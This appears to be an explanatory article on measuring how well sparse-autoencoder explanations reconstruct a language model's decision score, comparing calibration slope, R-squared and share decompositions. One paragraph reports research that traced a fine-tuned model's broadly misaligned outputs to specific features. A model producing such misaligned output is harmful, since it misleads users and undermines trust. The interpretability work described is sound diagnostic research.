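# Calibration slope versus R-squared as a measure of how well an explanation reconstructs a model's decisions

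## How a model's decision is rebuilt from an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. When a language model chooses between two answers, an explanation is often a list of internal signals, each with a number for how far it pushed the model towards one answer or the other. Adding these numbers gives a rebuilt score, which a researcher can compare with the actual score that determined the model's choice. Calibration slope and R-squared both measure how well the rebuilt and actual scores agree over many questions. The slope measures whether the rebuilt scores follow the actual ones at the right scale, while R-squared measures how much of the variation in the actual scores they reproduce. The two values can differ widely for the same explanation.

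### The decision score

Suppose a model is asked whether a whale is a mammal and must answer yes or no. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the end of the question, the model has produced a long vector of numbers called its final activation. From this vector it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

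The step from activation to logit is a simple one. The model stores a vector of weights w for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product of w with the activation, once a normalisation layer has rescaled the activation. The difference between two logits is therefore also a dot product, taken with the difference of the two weight vectors, and He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, define it in just this way. For the whale question it is

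y = logit(yes) − logit(no)

This is the decision score. A positive y means that yes is more probable than no, and the size of y gives the strength of the preference. At y = 2, yes is e² or about 7.4 times as probable as no. Some researchers calculate the same score from probabilities. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model prefers "is" or "are" after "The teacher", and takes the log probability of one verb minus that of the other. This equals the difference between their logits, because a log probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, which is the same for both verbs.

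Working with logits is practical because contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities, a distinction that *IG-Lens* (2026) draws between the existing additive methods and its own. Suppose a signal adds 2 to the decision score. If the score was 0 before, the probability of yes (counting only yes and no) rises from 50% to 88%. If the score was already 4, the same addition raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. The signal's effect on the probability therefore depends on what else is present, even though its size in logits is fixed. Taking a difference of logits also cancels any constant added to all of them, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out, and such a constant is irrelevant to the choice.

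### What a sparse autoencoder does

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the activation in more readable units. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction for that entry, then adds up the results and a constant vector. Each direction, with its strength, is a feature. Training rewards a small squared distance between the original activation and the rewritten one, as well as few active features. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for a small model, Pythia-70M, have 64 features for every number in the activation.

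No rewriting of this kind is perfect, so Marks and colleagues carry the leftover as a term of its own. For an activation x the identity is

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + e

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i (zero or positive), vᵢ is its direction, b is the constant vector and e is the error. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same decomposition, with the constant written out.

People describe features by looking at the texts that activate them. In the circuits of Marks and colleagues, for instance, some features detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The reconstruction is calculated only from the features' strengths and directions, so it can be numerically accurate even when the descriptions are wrong.

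### From the activation to three parts of the score

Suppose that the autoencoder reads the final activation, just before the last normalisation layer. In many current models this layer divides x by a single number s, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Those learned weights are the same for every input, so one can multiply them into w(yes) − w(no) once and for all. Call the result d. It is the direction that separates the two answers, and the decision score becomes

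y = (d · x) / s

Now put the autoencoder's identity in place of x. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, which gives

y = Σ fᵢ(d · vᵢ)/s + (d · b)/s + (d · e)/s

or, in words, decision score = features + bias + error. Each feature contributes its strength, times the extent to which its direction points towards yes, divided by the scale. The table works through one case with invented figures, two active features and s = 2.

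| Part | Strength | Projection on d | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature: sea mammals | 6 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Feature: fish-like bodies | 4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Constant (bias) | – | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Error | – | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | +2.0 |

The features contribute 2.0 and the bias 0.5, so the reconstruction ŷ is 2.5. The model's actual score is 2.0, and the error accounts for the difference of 0.5.

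The effect of the bias depends on what the autoencoder decomposes. He and colleagues train theirs on the tokens' weight vectors instead of on activations. Their bias is an average weight vector common to all tokens, so it cancels when one token's score is subtracted from another's. The bias b of an activation autoencoder does not cancel in this way, because b need not be perpendicular to d, and it consistently pushes the reconstruction towards one of the answers. The size of this push varies slightly between inputs because d · b is fixed but s changes.

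### What has to stay fixed

The derivation makes a choice in dividing every term by the same s, because s depends on the whole activation x, including the error, so the division is not linear in x. The usual solution is to run the model once on the question, record s, and treat it as a constant for that question. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this for LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation layer, and notes that it leaves the computed result unchanged. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) likewise divides the output of every layer by the root mean square of the final activation, and the contributions then sum to the token's logit. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which is linear and can be included in d, and adds a learned shift, which only adds a constant to the bias.

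Under other conventions, the terms no longer add up to the model's score. One is to normalise each feature separately, which *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* does in its experiments and calls an approximation. Another is to delete the error from the activation and let the model compute a new scale s′ from what remains. With root-mean-square normalisation, the rebuilt score would then be (features + bias) × s/s′. The favoured answer would stay the same, but the size of the score would change by a factor that differs from case to case, which would affect a measure of scale such as the calibration slope.

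With s held fixed, the parts' contributions add up exactly to the score, but removing a part also changes s, so its contribution may not match the effect of removing it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this mismatch in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), they computed the contribution to the correct token's logit with s at its recorded value, and compared it with the true change in the logit after subtracting the head's output and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm. The three-part sum therefore describes how a score was composed on one run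 of the model, and measuring the effect of removing a part requires a separate experiment.

Some models apply a nonlinear function to the logits after computing them, and in those models the sum holds only for the logits before that step. The Gemma 4 models, for example, pass each logit z through 30·tanh(z/30), so He and colleagues left them out of their main comparison of methods. The autoencoder may also read an earlier layer, in which case the rest of the network lies between the features and the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with this by freezing the normalisation scales and attention patterns and replacing the remaining nonlinear layers with features of their own. Approximating each feature's effect by a gradient takes less compute, but the sum is then no longer exact.

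### Why the error has to stay out of the test

With the error included, the three parts always add up to y, because the error is defined as whatever remains of the activation after the other terms are subtracted. A dictionary of random directions with random strengths would also add up to y, but with a larger error. Comparing the full sum with the model's score can therefore only reveal a mistake in the code. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for reward models (networks that grade an answer with a single number), checks its code this way, with tests that require the contributions plus a constant to match the model's reward to floating-point precision.

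The reconstruction, which is the sum of the features and the bias, can be wrong, so He and colleagues test theirs before adding the residual. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" above "insect" by 20.37 logits. The features contribute 20.43 and the residual −0.06, so the reconstruction is nearly exact in this case. Over 8,009 such differences in six models, the reconstruction gave the higher score to the same token as the model in 92.6% of cases. Its median relative error was 10.1%, but in one case in twenty it was off by more than 2.3 logits.

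A reconstruction can differ widely from the original model when it relies more on features. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement for an 18-layer model in which features stand in for the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. The largest version produced the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Once they added error terms and froze the nonlinear quantities for a given prompt, the outputs matched exactly. They caution that this match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

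The test has to measure the decision itself, because an autoencoder can rewrite activations well in general, as it was trained to do, and still get the decision score wrong. The score depends on one direction out of thousands, and an error that is small overall can lie largely along that direction. He et al. found something similar when they replaced the token weights of whole models with reconstructed ones. In two Gemma 4 models of different sizes, the reconstruction captured about 83% of the variance in the weights in both, but the larger model kept its top token on 74% of the tested activations and the smaller on only 33%.

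Developers already use feature attributions to investigate unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI examined a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad completions to the same prompts and used the gradient approximation to rank features by how much more they contributed to the bad ones. They then amplified or suppressed the top 100 features while the model wrote new text. The highest-ranked feature, which they associate with provocative and extreme language, raised misalignment by 53% when amplified in a healthy model, so the experiment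 supported the attribution. However, such a ranking can only identify causes for which the dictionary has a feature, and a poor reconstruction of the decision suggests that some may be missing.

### The three measures in formulas

Suppose a researcher has an actual score y and a reconstruction ŷ for each of many cases. All sums below run over the cases, and ȳ is the average of the actual scores.

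Regression through the origin fits a line with no intercept. With the actual scores on the horizontal axis and the reconstructions on the vertical one, the line that minimises the squared vertical distances has the slope

calibration slope = Σ ŷy / Σ y²

R-squared compares the squared errors of the reconstruction with the squared variation of the actual scores around their average:

R-squared = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

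Uncentred R-squared takes the variation around zero instead:

uncentred R-squared = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ y²

Both forms use the reconstructions without first fitting a line to them. For example, adding two more invented cases to the whale question gives actual scores of 2, 4 and −3 and reconstructions of 2.5, 3 and −2. The products of each actual score and its reconstruction add up to 23, and the squared actual scores add up to 29, so the calibration slope is 23/29, or 0.79. The squared errors add up to 2.25. The actual scores average 1 and their squared distances from that average add up to 26, so R-squared is 1 − 2.25/26, or 0.91. The uncentred form divides by 29 instead of 26 and gives 0.92.

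## The case for the slope as a measure of scale

An explanation can favour the right answer in every case and still account for only part of the model's preference. If the model prefers yes by 4 logits and the explained parts add up to 2, half of the preference is unexplained. The calibration slope measures what fraction of the actual score the reconstruction recovers on average. The argument for using the slope is that this fraction matters in its own right, and R-squared mixes it with a different kind of error.

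Other common measures don't show what fraction of the logit difference is reconstructed. He et al., for example, judge their reconstructed logit differences by sign agreement and relative error. Sign agreement doesn't measure size, and a relative error of 10% can mean that every reconstruction is 10% too small, or that half are 10% too large and half are 10% too small. The slope is 0.9 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

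### An average of ratios

For a single case, the obvious measure of scale is the ratio ŷ/y, the rebuilt score divided by the actual one. The calibration slope is an average of these ratios in which each case has the weight y². This follows from the definition, because ŷy equals y² times ŷ/y:

slope = Σ ŷy / Σ y² = Σ y²(ŷ/y) / Σ y²

A case with y = 0 has no ratio, and it adds nothing to either sum.

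In the three invented cases from the whale example, with actual scores of 2, 4 and −3, the ratios are 1.25, 0.75 and 0.67. Their plain average is 0.89, but the slope is 0.79, because the case with a score of 4 has more than half the total weight and its ratio is only 0.75.

The weights keep near-ties from dominating the result. Suppose a fourth case has an actual score of 0.1 and a reconstruction of 0.6. The miss is only half a logit, but the ratio is 6, which would raise the plain average to 2.17. The slope would still round to 0.79. But the weights also make strong preferences count much more than weak ones. A case with a score of 10 has a hundred times the weight of one with a score of 1, so a good slope is weak evidence about close decisions.

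The line goes through the origin because a decision score of zero has a fixed meaning, a tie between the two answers. Adding an intercept changes what the slope measures. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) fits a line with an intercept to compare a language model's values for four types of room with the values from real rooms, which are on the horizontal axis as here. A slope of 1 then means full agreement and a slope of 0 means that the model is indifferent to the type of room, while the intercept absorbs any constant offset. In a decision score, a constant offset always favours the same answer and can reverse a close choice, so the line goes through the origin to keep the offset in the comparison.

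The same work treats its slope as only descriptive because it is based on four points, and gives an interval from resampling the rooms 5,000 times. A slope calculated from a small set of prompts needs an interval for the same reason.

### Separating scale from scatter

The fitted line divides each reconstruction into a part that is proportional to the actual score and a remainder. The remainder is the scatter, r:

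r = ŷ − slope × y

Multiplying r by y and adding up over the cases gives Σ ŷy − slope × Σ y², which is zero by the definition of the slope. The scatter is therefore unrelated to the actual scores, in the sense that their products cancel out. The error of a reconstruction can now be written as

y − ŷ = (1 − slope) × y − r

Squaring this and summing over the cases produces a cross term with Σ ry in it, which vanishes. Dividing what is left by Σ y² gives an identity for uncentred R-squared:

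uncentred R-squared = 1 − (1 − slope)² − S, where S = Σ r² / Σ y²

Either scatter or the wrong scale can thus lower a reconstruction's R-squared. The slope determines the middle term but contains no information about S.

The identity also shows that moderate errors of scale lower R-squared only slightly, because they are squared. A reconstruction that is exactly 20% too small in every case has a slope of 0.8 and an R-squared of 0.96. Someone who reads only the R-squared might conclude that the explanation is nearly complete, although it misses a fifth of every decision score.

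Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, use a close relative of this identity. They study how a trained model's predictions shift when someone changes the target values in its training data, and they compare the shifts that a formula predicts with the shifts after refitting the model. Their version of R-squared measures variation around the average:

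R-squared = 2ρα − α² − β²

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and true shifts, α is the spread of the predicted shifts divided by that of the true ones, and β is the difference between their averages, in units of the true spread. ρα is the slope of a line fitted with an intercept, in the same direction as the calibration slope. Rearranging the formula gives 1 − (1 − ρα)² − α²(1 − ρ²) − β², which has the same scale and scatter terms as the identity above, plus a term for a constant offset.

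They keep scale in the score because correlation ignores it. Influence functions, one of the methods they test, estimate how predictions depend on the weight of each training example. When predicting the effect of changed targets, these estimates shrink towards zero as the model fits its training data more closely, and correlation cannot detect this. On the MAGIC dataset, the predicted shifts had only 0.30 times the spread of the true ones.

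Comparing spreads is not enough either. As a control, Geertsema and Geertsema shuffled the true shifts so that they were no longer paired with their predictions. The two sets had the same spread (α = 1.00), but their correlation was close to zero and R-squared was about −1. The slope, ρ times α, was therefore also close to zero. It measures the scale of the part of the predictions that varies with the actual scores, so unrelated variation cannot raise it.

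Both axes also need the same unit. On another of their datasets, α for influence functions was 0.68, but they do not interpret this as shrinkage, because the value depends on the unit of the training targets. A decision score and its reconstruction are both in logits, so a slope of 1 has a definite meaning.

### Equal R-squared, different faults

Suppose the actual scores in four cases are 4, 2, −2 and −4. The table compares three invented reconstructions. The actual scores average zero, so both forms of R-squared give the same value.

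| Reconstruction | Rebuilt scores | Slope | S | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 5, 0, −4, −3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 6, −2, −6, −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have the same R-squared but opposite faults. A halves every score, with no scatter. B misses each case by 1 or 2 logits, but its errors balance out, and on average it recovers the full strength of the model's preferences.

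A defender of the slope concludes that R-squared cannot show whether an explanation accounts for a whole decision. In A, half of each score comes from outside the explanation, always in the same direction. This suggests a systematic problem, such as a group of features missing from the dictionary or a procedure that underestimates the features it has. In B, nothing is missing on average, and the errors may come from many small influences that push different cases in different directions. For a researcher who wants to know whether the explained features account for the model's preference, this difference matters more than a difference in R-squared, and the slope shows it.

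The comparison can also favour A. A ranks the four cases correctly and gets every sign right, while B predicts no preference in the second case, where the model prefers the first answer by 2 logits. Doubling A's predictions would make them match the model exactly, but B's errors can't be corrected by rescaling. The slope therefore identifies the kind of fault, but which fault is worse depends on what the explanation is for.

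An R-squared of zero is even more ambiguous. C has the right scale, with a slope of 1, but so much scatter that its R-squared is zero and one of its four signs is wrong. A reconstruction that is zero in every case also has an R-squared of zero, but with a slope of 0 and no scatter. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) provides a real example close to the second case. It examines a neural network that predicts how well chemically modified strands of RNA silence a gene, and looks at interactions, meaning how much the effect of two modifications together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The network's mean squared error on 140 interactions was 0.068335, compared with 0.068205 for predicting zero every time. This amounts to an uncentred R-squared of about −0.002. It is so low because the network's predicted interactions were nearly zero, so its slope would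 also be close to 0.

A constant offset can also contribute to S. The rebuilt scores in B average −0.5, while the actual scores average zero. Subtracting the averages first, as Geertsema and Geertsema do, shows that this offset accounts for 0.025 of B's S of 0.25. The rest varies from case to case. When the actual scores do not average zero, an offset also changes the slope.

### Where errors of scale come from

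The slope is useful mainly if reconstructions are often too small or too large across the board. Reconstructions from sparse autoencoders tend to be too small, a known problem called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace shrinkage to the L1 penalty, a term in the training objective that adds up the strengths of all active features and multiplies the sum by a constant λ. The penalty is meant to keep most features inactive, but making the active ones weaker also lowers it.

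Their simplest example has one feature, a true strength of 1 and λ = 1. The autoencoder sets the strength f to minimise (1 − f)² + f, which gives f = 0.5. The reconstruction is half the correct size, although f = 1 would have been exact. The same calculation for a true strength of 4 gives 3.5, so the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the strength instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. If these were the only two cases and the feature alone determined the decision score, the slope would be 14.5/17, or 0.85. A slope below 1 therefore does not necessarily mean that every case falls short by the same percentage.

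Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage by finding the number that all reconstructed activations should be divided by to bring them as close as possible to the originals. They call this number the relative reconstruction bias. It is 1 for an unbiased autoencoder and below 1 when there is shrinkage. Their gated autoencoder has one component that determines which features are active and another that estimates their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the first. They trained it on models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that it removes shrinkage at typical settings and needs about half as many active features for similar accuracy.

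A simpler remedy would be to train an ordinary autoencoder and increase the strengths afterwards. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this is not always enough, because the penalty may also make the autoencoder learn worse directions, and they report evidence that this happens. Correcting the slope to 1 would not fix those directions.

Errors of scale also arise when researchers use a gradient to predict the effect of an intervention. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested such predictions on a small transformer that had learned to predict sequences from two random processes with hidden states. Erramilli changed the model's activations at 32 combinations of layer and token position, often several at a time, and compared the effects with those predicted by attribution patching, which extrapolates from the gradient. Large changes had less effect than attribution patching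 predicted, because the model's response levels off.

Erramilli then multiplied all the predictions by a single fitted number. For the larger of two sizes of intervention, this raised the average R-squared on new interventions from 0.818 to 0.960. About 78% of the missing R-squared was therefore an error of scale. A method that estimated the effects directly from interventions reached 0.969. For the smaller interventions, the multiplier raised R-squared from 0.943 to 0.963, about a third of what was missing. Eight test interventions were enough to estimate the multiplier fairly well, giving an R-squared of 0.948 for the larger interventions.

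These results concern predicted effects of interventions, not reconstructed scores, but they support one part of the argument for the slope, that separating scale from other errors helps a researcher decide what to do next. If scale is the main problem, a single correction removes most of the error; otherwise, further work on that correction is wasted. Erramilli gives the example of an effect that appears only when two components change together, which cannot be reproduced by multiplying a sum of their separate effects.

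### The direction of the regression

The term calibration slope comes from clinical prediction, where it usually means the slope of a regression in the other direction. The statistician David Cox described the underlying test in 1958. It converts stated probabilities to log-odds and fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on them. If the probabilities are right, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Clinical researchers later adopted the test for models that predict a patient's risk. They take a slope below 1 as a sign that the predictions are too extreme, typically because the model overfits the patients it was developed on. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a stated risk of 88% corresponds to an actual risk of 73%.

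This direction suits a doctor, who has the prediction and wants to know what will happen. *X-CAL* (Goldstein, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses Pepe and Janes's (2013) definition of calibration, which says that among patients with a stated risk r, the event should happen to a fraction r. It warns that a badly calibrated model could predict six months of survival for patients who would live for years. Tests from the 1980s onward compared predicted and observed numbers of events at one chosen time. A later test by Haider and colleagues (2020) covers all times at once, and *X-CAL* turns it into a training objective. Economists have a similar tradition. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) regressed actual values on forecasts, and Geertsema and Geertsema use a formula from that work.

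A researcher testing an explanation already knows the actual score and wants to know how much of it the explained parts recover, so the actual score goes on the horizontal axis. The resulting slope is also practical because the contributions of separate parts add up. The clinical direction gives the reverse slope, Σ ŷy / Σ ŷ², which measures how much to stretch or shrink the reconstructions to match the actual scores.

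The two slopes react differently to scatter. Because ŷ is slope × y plus r, and the products of r and y cancel out, Σ ŷ² equals (slope² + S) × Σ y². Putting this into the definition gives

reverse slope = slope / (slope² + S)

More scatter therefore lowers the reverse slope but does not change the calibration slope. The reverse slopes of A, B and C are 2, 0.8 and 0.5. A's is above 1 because its values need doubling. B and C have the right scale by the calibration slope, but their extreme values are partly scatter, so a reader who had only the reconstructions should move those values towards zero.

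The product of the two slopes is the uncentred R-squared after the best possible rescaling. It is 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. A multiplier like Erramilli's is a reverse slope if it is fitted by least squares. The relative reconstruction bias of Rajamanoharan and colleagues is the reciprocal of a reverse slope, calculated on whole activations instead of decision scores. In the example, it would be 0.5 for A, 1.25 for B and 2 for C, so scatter can raise it and hide shrinkage.

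One argument for the reverse slope is that it equals 1 when the predictions have no systematic error, while the calibration slope can still fall below 1. Suppose an explanation identifies only which answer the model prefers, and rebuilds the scores 4, 2, −2 and −4 as 3, 3, −3 and −3. These are the best values possible with that information, because each is the average of the actual scores on its side. The reverse slope is exactly 1, but the calibration slope is only 0.9. Whenever no rescaling can reduce the squared error, Σ ŷy equals Σ ŷ² and the calibration slope equals uncentred R-squared, so any remaining error pulls it below 1. A value below 1 therefore shows that the reconstruction recovers less than the full score, but it does not prove shrinkage in the training sense, since the cause may be either underestimated features or missing information.

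A model can also be designed so that the two measures coincide. *findr* (2026) scores credit applicants with a readable linear part plus a neural network, and makes the two parts uncorrelated. It reports the readable part's share of the final logit's variance. Because the parts are uncorrelated, this share equals both R-squared and the slope from regressing the readable part on the final logit with an intercept. A sparse autoencoder's error can be correlated with its features in the direction of a decision, so the slope and R-squared can differ there.

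Baraka and Probst (2026), in *FloDR*, require a prediction to pass separate tests of slope and R-squared. Their method draws two-dimensional maps of complex data and predicts how much the original data varies at each point. They regress measurements from held-out data on these predictions, with an intercept, and accept the result only if the slope is between 0.7 and 1.3 and R-squared is at least 0.6. They chose these limits by simulating their own problem, but the limits can also be applied to the example. If R-squared refers to the fitted line, A has a slope of 2 and an R-squared of 1, so it fails only on scale. B has 0.82 for both and passes, and C has 0.53 for both and fails.

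Taking logarithms before fitting the slope can completely hide an error of scale. Baraka and Probst take logarithms for one of their quantities, and they point out that a constant-factor error then shifts only the intercept and leaves the slope at 1, so they add a separate test of magnitude. Reconstruction A halves every score, but its slope would be 1 if it were fitted to the logarithms of the absolute scores.

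A reported slope is therefore ambiguous unless the report states which variable was on the horizontal axis and whether the line had an intercept. If the actual scores are on the horizontal axis and the line has no intercept, a slope of 0.8 means that the reconstruction recovers four fifths of the score on average. If the reconstructions are on the horizontal axis, a slope of 0.8 can describe B, which recovers all of the score.

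## How the slope divides into features, bias and error

A reconstruction adds up the features and the bias, so its calibration slope alone cannot show how much comes from each. A researcher can fit separate lines through the origin for the features, the bias and the error, each with the actual scores on the horizontal axis. The three slopes add up to 1, and each is that part's share of the decision score.

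### Why the shares add up

Write F for the total contribution of all features in a case, B for the bias and E for the error, so that y = F + B + E. Multiplying both sides by y and adding up over the cases gives

Σ y² = Σ Fy + Σ By + Σ Ey

and dividing by Σ y² gives

1 = Σ Fy / Σ y² + Σ By / Σ y² + Σ Ey / Σ y²

Each share is the slope formula with one part in place of the reconstruction. Since the reconstruction is F + B, its slope is the feature share plus the bias share, which equals 1 minus the error share.

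The proof holds for any number of cases, any distribution of the parts and any correlations between them, but the parts must add up to y in every case. If the contributions are approximate, for instance because they come from a gradient, the shares add up to the slope of the approximate total, which may not be 1.

The table shows four invented cases with decision scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1.

| Part | Contribution in the four cases | Sum of products with y | Share | Sum of squares |
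|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 22 | 22/36 = 0.61 | 14 |
| Bias | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8/36 = 0.22 | 4 |
| Error | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 6 | 6/36 = 0.17 | 2 |
| Decision score | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 36 | 1 | 36 |

The reconstruction has a slope of 30/36, or 0.83, and the features supply 22 of the 30.

Reverse slopes do not add up in this way because, unlike the shares, they have different denominators. Regressing the actual scores separately on the features, the bias and the error gives slopes of 22/14 (1.57), 8/4 (2) and 6/2 (3), while the reverse slope of the reconstruction is 30/26 (1.15).

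### Where the cross terms go

Another way to compare the parts is by their squared sizes. In the example these are 14, 4 and 2, which makes 14/36, 4/36 and 2/36 of the squared scores. Together they come to only 20/36. The other 16/36 lies in the cross terms, which appear when one squares a sum:

Σ y² = Σ F² + Σ B² + Σ E² + 2Σ FB + 2Σ FE + 2Σ BE

Here Σ FB and Σ FE are both 4 and Σ BE is 0, so the cross terms add up to 16. A cross term is positive when two parts mostly push towards the same answer and negative when they mostly push towards opposite answers. It depends on both parts, and the squares alone give no reason to assign it to either one.

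The slope gives each part half of every cross term it is in. This follows from replacing y with its parts:

Σ Fy = Σ F(F + B + E) = Σ F² + Σ FB + Σ FE

The sum is 14 + 4 + 4 = 22 for the features, 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 for the bias, and 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 for the error.

The error's share is thus three times its squared size. It pushes towards yes in the case where the features do so most strongly, and towards no in the case where they favour no. Uncentred R-squared counts only the error's squares, so it is 1 − 2/36, or 0.94, well above the slope of 0.83. The general relation is

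slope = uncentred R-squared − Σ ŷE / Σ y²

The two measures therefore differ by half of the cross term between the reconstruction and the error. The slope is lower than uncentred R-squared when the error tends to reinforce the reconstruction, and higher when the error tends to oppose it.

### How to read a share

Each share is a weighted average, across cases, of the ratio between that part and the actual score y. The weights are y², as they are for the slope as a whole. In the example, the features supply 60%, 67%, 0% and 100% of the four scores. The first case has 25/36 of the weight, so the average, 61%, is close to that case's 60%. Leaving this case out would raise the feature share to 64% but cut the error share from 17% to 9%. With few cases, it's worth checking whether one strong preference determines the result.

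The bias share depends heavily on the choice of questions. If the bias is the same in every case, its share is B × Σ y / Σ y². In the example, the share is positive because the bias favours yes and the scores add up to 8 in favour of yes. If the scores added up to zero, the same bias would have a share of zero, though it would still push every score towards yes by 1 logit. A small bias share can therefore mean either that the bias is small or that the positive and negative scores nearly cancel out.

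Similarly, a reconstruction can have an error share of zero and still have error, because the share measures only the part of the error that grows in proportion to the score. Reconstruction B from the earlier comparison misses every score, but its slope is 1, so its error share is zero.

Shares also have no fixed limits. If the actual scores are 2 and 4 and the reconstructions are 3 and 6, the slope is 1.5 and the error share is −0.5. The error is negative in both cases because the explained parts add up to more than the actual score. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) gives a similar example about dividing a portfolio's risk among its investments. One investment's return is always −2 times the other's, and the total variance is 1. The paper's rule assigns −1 to the smaller investment and 2 to the larger. An investor would call the smaller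 one a hedge because it reduces the portfolio's risk. A part with a negative share likewise reduces the model's preferences on average.

### Single features and groups

The feature share divides among the individual features in the same way. If feature i contributes cᵢ to the decision score, its share is Σ cᵢy / Σ y², and these shares add up to the feature share.

Suppose the example has just two features, one contributing 3, 3, 1 and 0 and the other 0, −1, −1 and −1. Their shares are 25/36 and −3/36, which add up to 22/36. The feature with the negative share always pushes towards no. Features typically push towards only one of the two answers, because a feature's strength is never negative and its direction is fixed. In the fourth case, where the model prefers no, this feature is the only one that contributes. Its share is negative because it also pushes towards no in two cases where the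 model prefers yes. So a negative share doesn't mean that a feature is spurious, and dropping all features with negative shares would remove part of the explanation for the no answers.

A group's share is the sum of its members' shares, and grouping features does not affect the shares of the others. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that grouping can change the other shares, even for independent variables, when one divides the standard deviation of a total instead of its variance. In their example with variances of 1, 4 and 9, treating the two larger variables as one raises the smallest variable's share from 12% to 15%. This cannot happen with products. The property is useful because autoencoders differ in how finely they divide the same information. If a larger dictionary replaces one feature with five narrower ones whose contributions add up to the old one's, every other share stays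 the same.

A group total can hide large contributions that cancel. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe four variables of equal variance, where three always have the same value and the fourth has the negative of that value. The fourth receives −50% of the total variance and each of the others receives 50%. A group made up of the fourth variable and one of the others would have a share of zero. A list of features ordered by absolute share could begin with two features that cancel each other in every case.

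In another of their examples, four variables again have the same variance, but two are always equal and the other two are always opposite. Each of the equal variables receives half of the total, and the opposite ones receive nothing. Two features with the same typical strength can therefore have very different shares, depending on which other features are active at the same time.

### Why a share is not a causal effect

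A feature share of 61% means that removing the features would reduce the model's preference by 61%, as a weighted average over the cases, if the normalisation scale s and everything else stayed fixed. This is because removing the features subtracts exactly their contribution from each score. In a real model, removing them also changes s, and the true effect can be quite different, as Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

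A part's share is also a poor guide to how many choices depend on it. Without the features, which have the largest share, the scores in the example would be 2, 1, 1 and 0. The model would still prefer yes in the first three cases and would be tied in the fourth, so no answer would be reversed.

The shares also don't identify causal relationships. Suppose an important signal is missing from the dictionary and tends to be active together with a known feature. Both contributions then rise and fall with the score, so both have positive shares. The shares would be the same if the known feature caused the missing signal, if the missing signal caused the feature, or if an earlier part of the network caused both. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases.

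### The same rule in economics

Economists developed a version of this rule to study incomes. A household's income is the sum of earnings, investment income, transfer payments and other sources, and Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, considered how much each source contributes to overall inequality. The rule is

share of a source = cov(source, total income) / var(total income)

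The covariance of two quantities is their average product after subtracting the average of each. Because the averages are subtracted, the share is the slope of a line fitted with an intercept to predict the source from total income. These slopes add up to 1, as slopes through the origin do.

In the example, the covariance rule assigns 14/20 to the features, nothing to the bias and 6/20 to the error. The bias gets nothing because it is the same in every case. This makes sense for inequality, since an equal payment to every household does not add to the variance of incomes. For a model's decision, raw products include the bias's constant push, as does the line through the origin. Swapping the labels of the two answers in some cases also leaves raw products unchanged, but generally changes covariances.

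Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare (1997), in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics*, used the covariance rule to study why output per worker differs between countries. The logarithm of output per worker is the sum of a term for physical and human capital and a term for productivity, and they regressed each term on the total. For a country whose output per worker is 1% above average, they interpreted the two coefficients as how much of that 1% one should expect to find in capital and how much in productivity.

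A common objection to this method is that splitting the cross terms equally is only a convention. For example, high productivity may lead a country to accumulate more capital. Half of the cross term between the two would then count towards capital, even though it is an effect of productivity. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare reduced this problem by measuring capital relative to output, so that capital accumulated in response to higher productivity counts as productivity.

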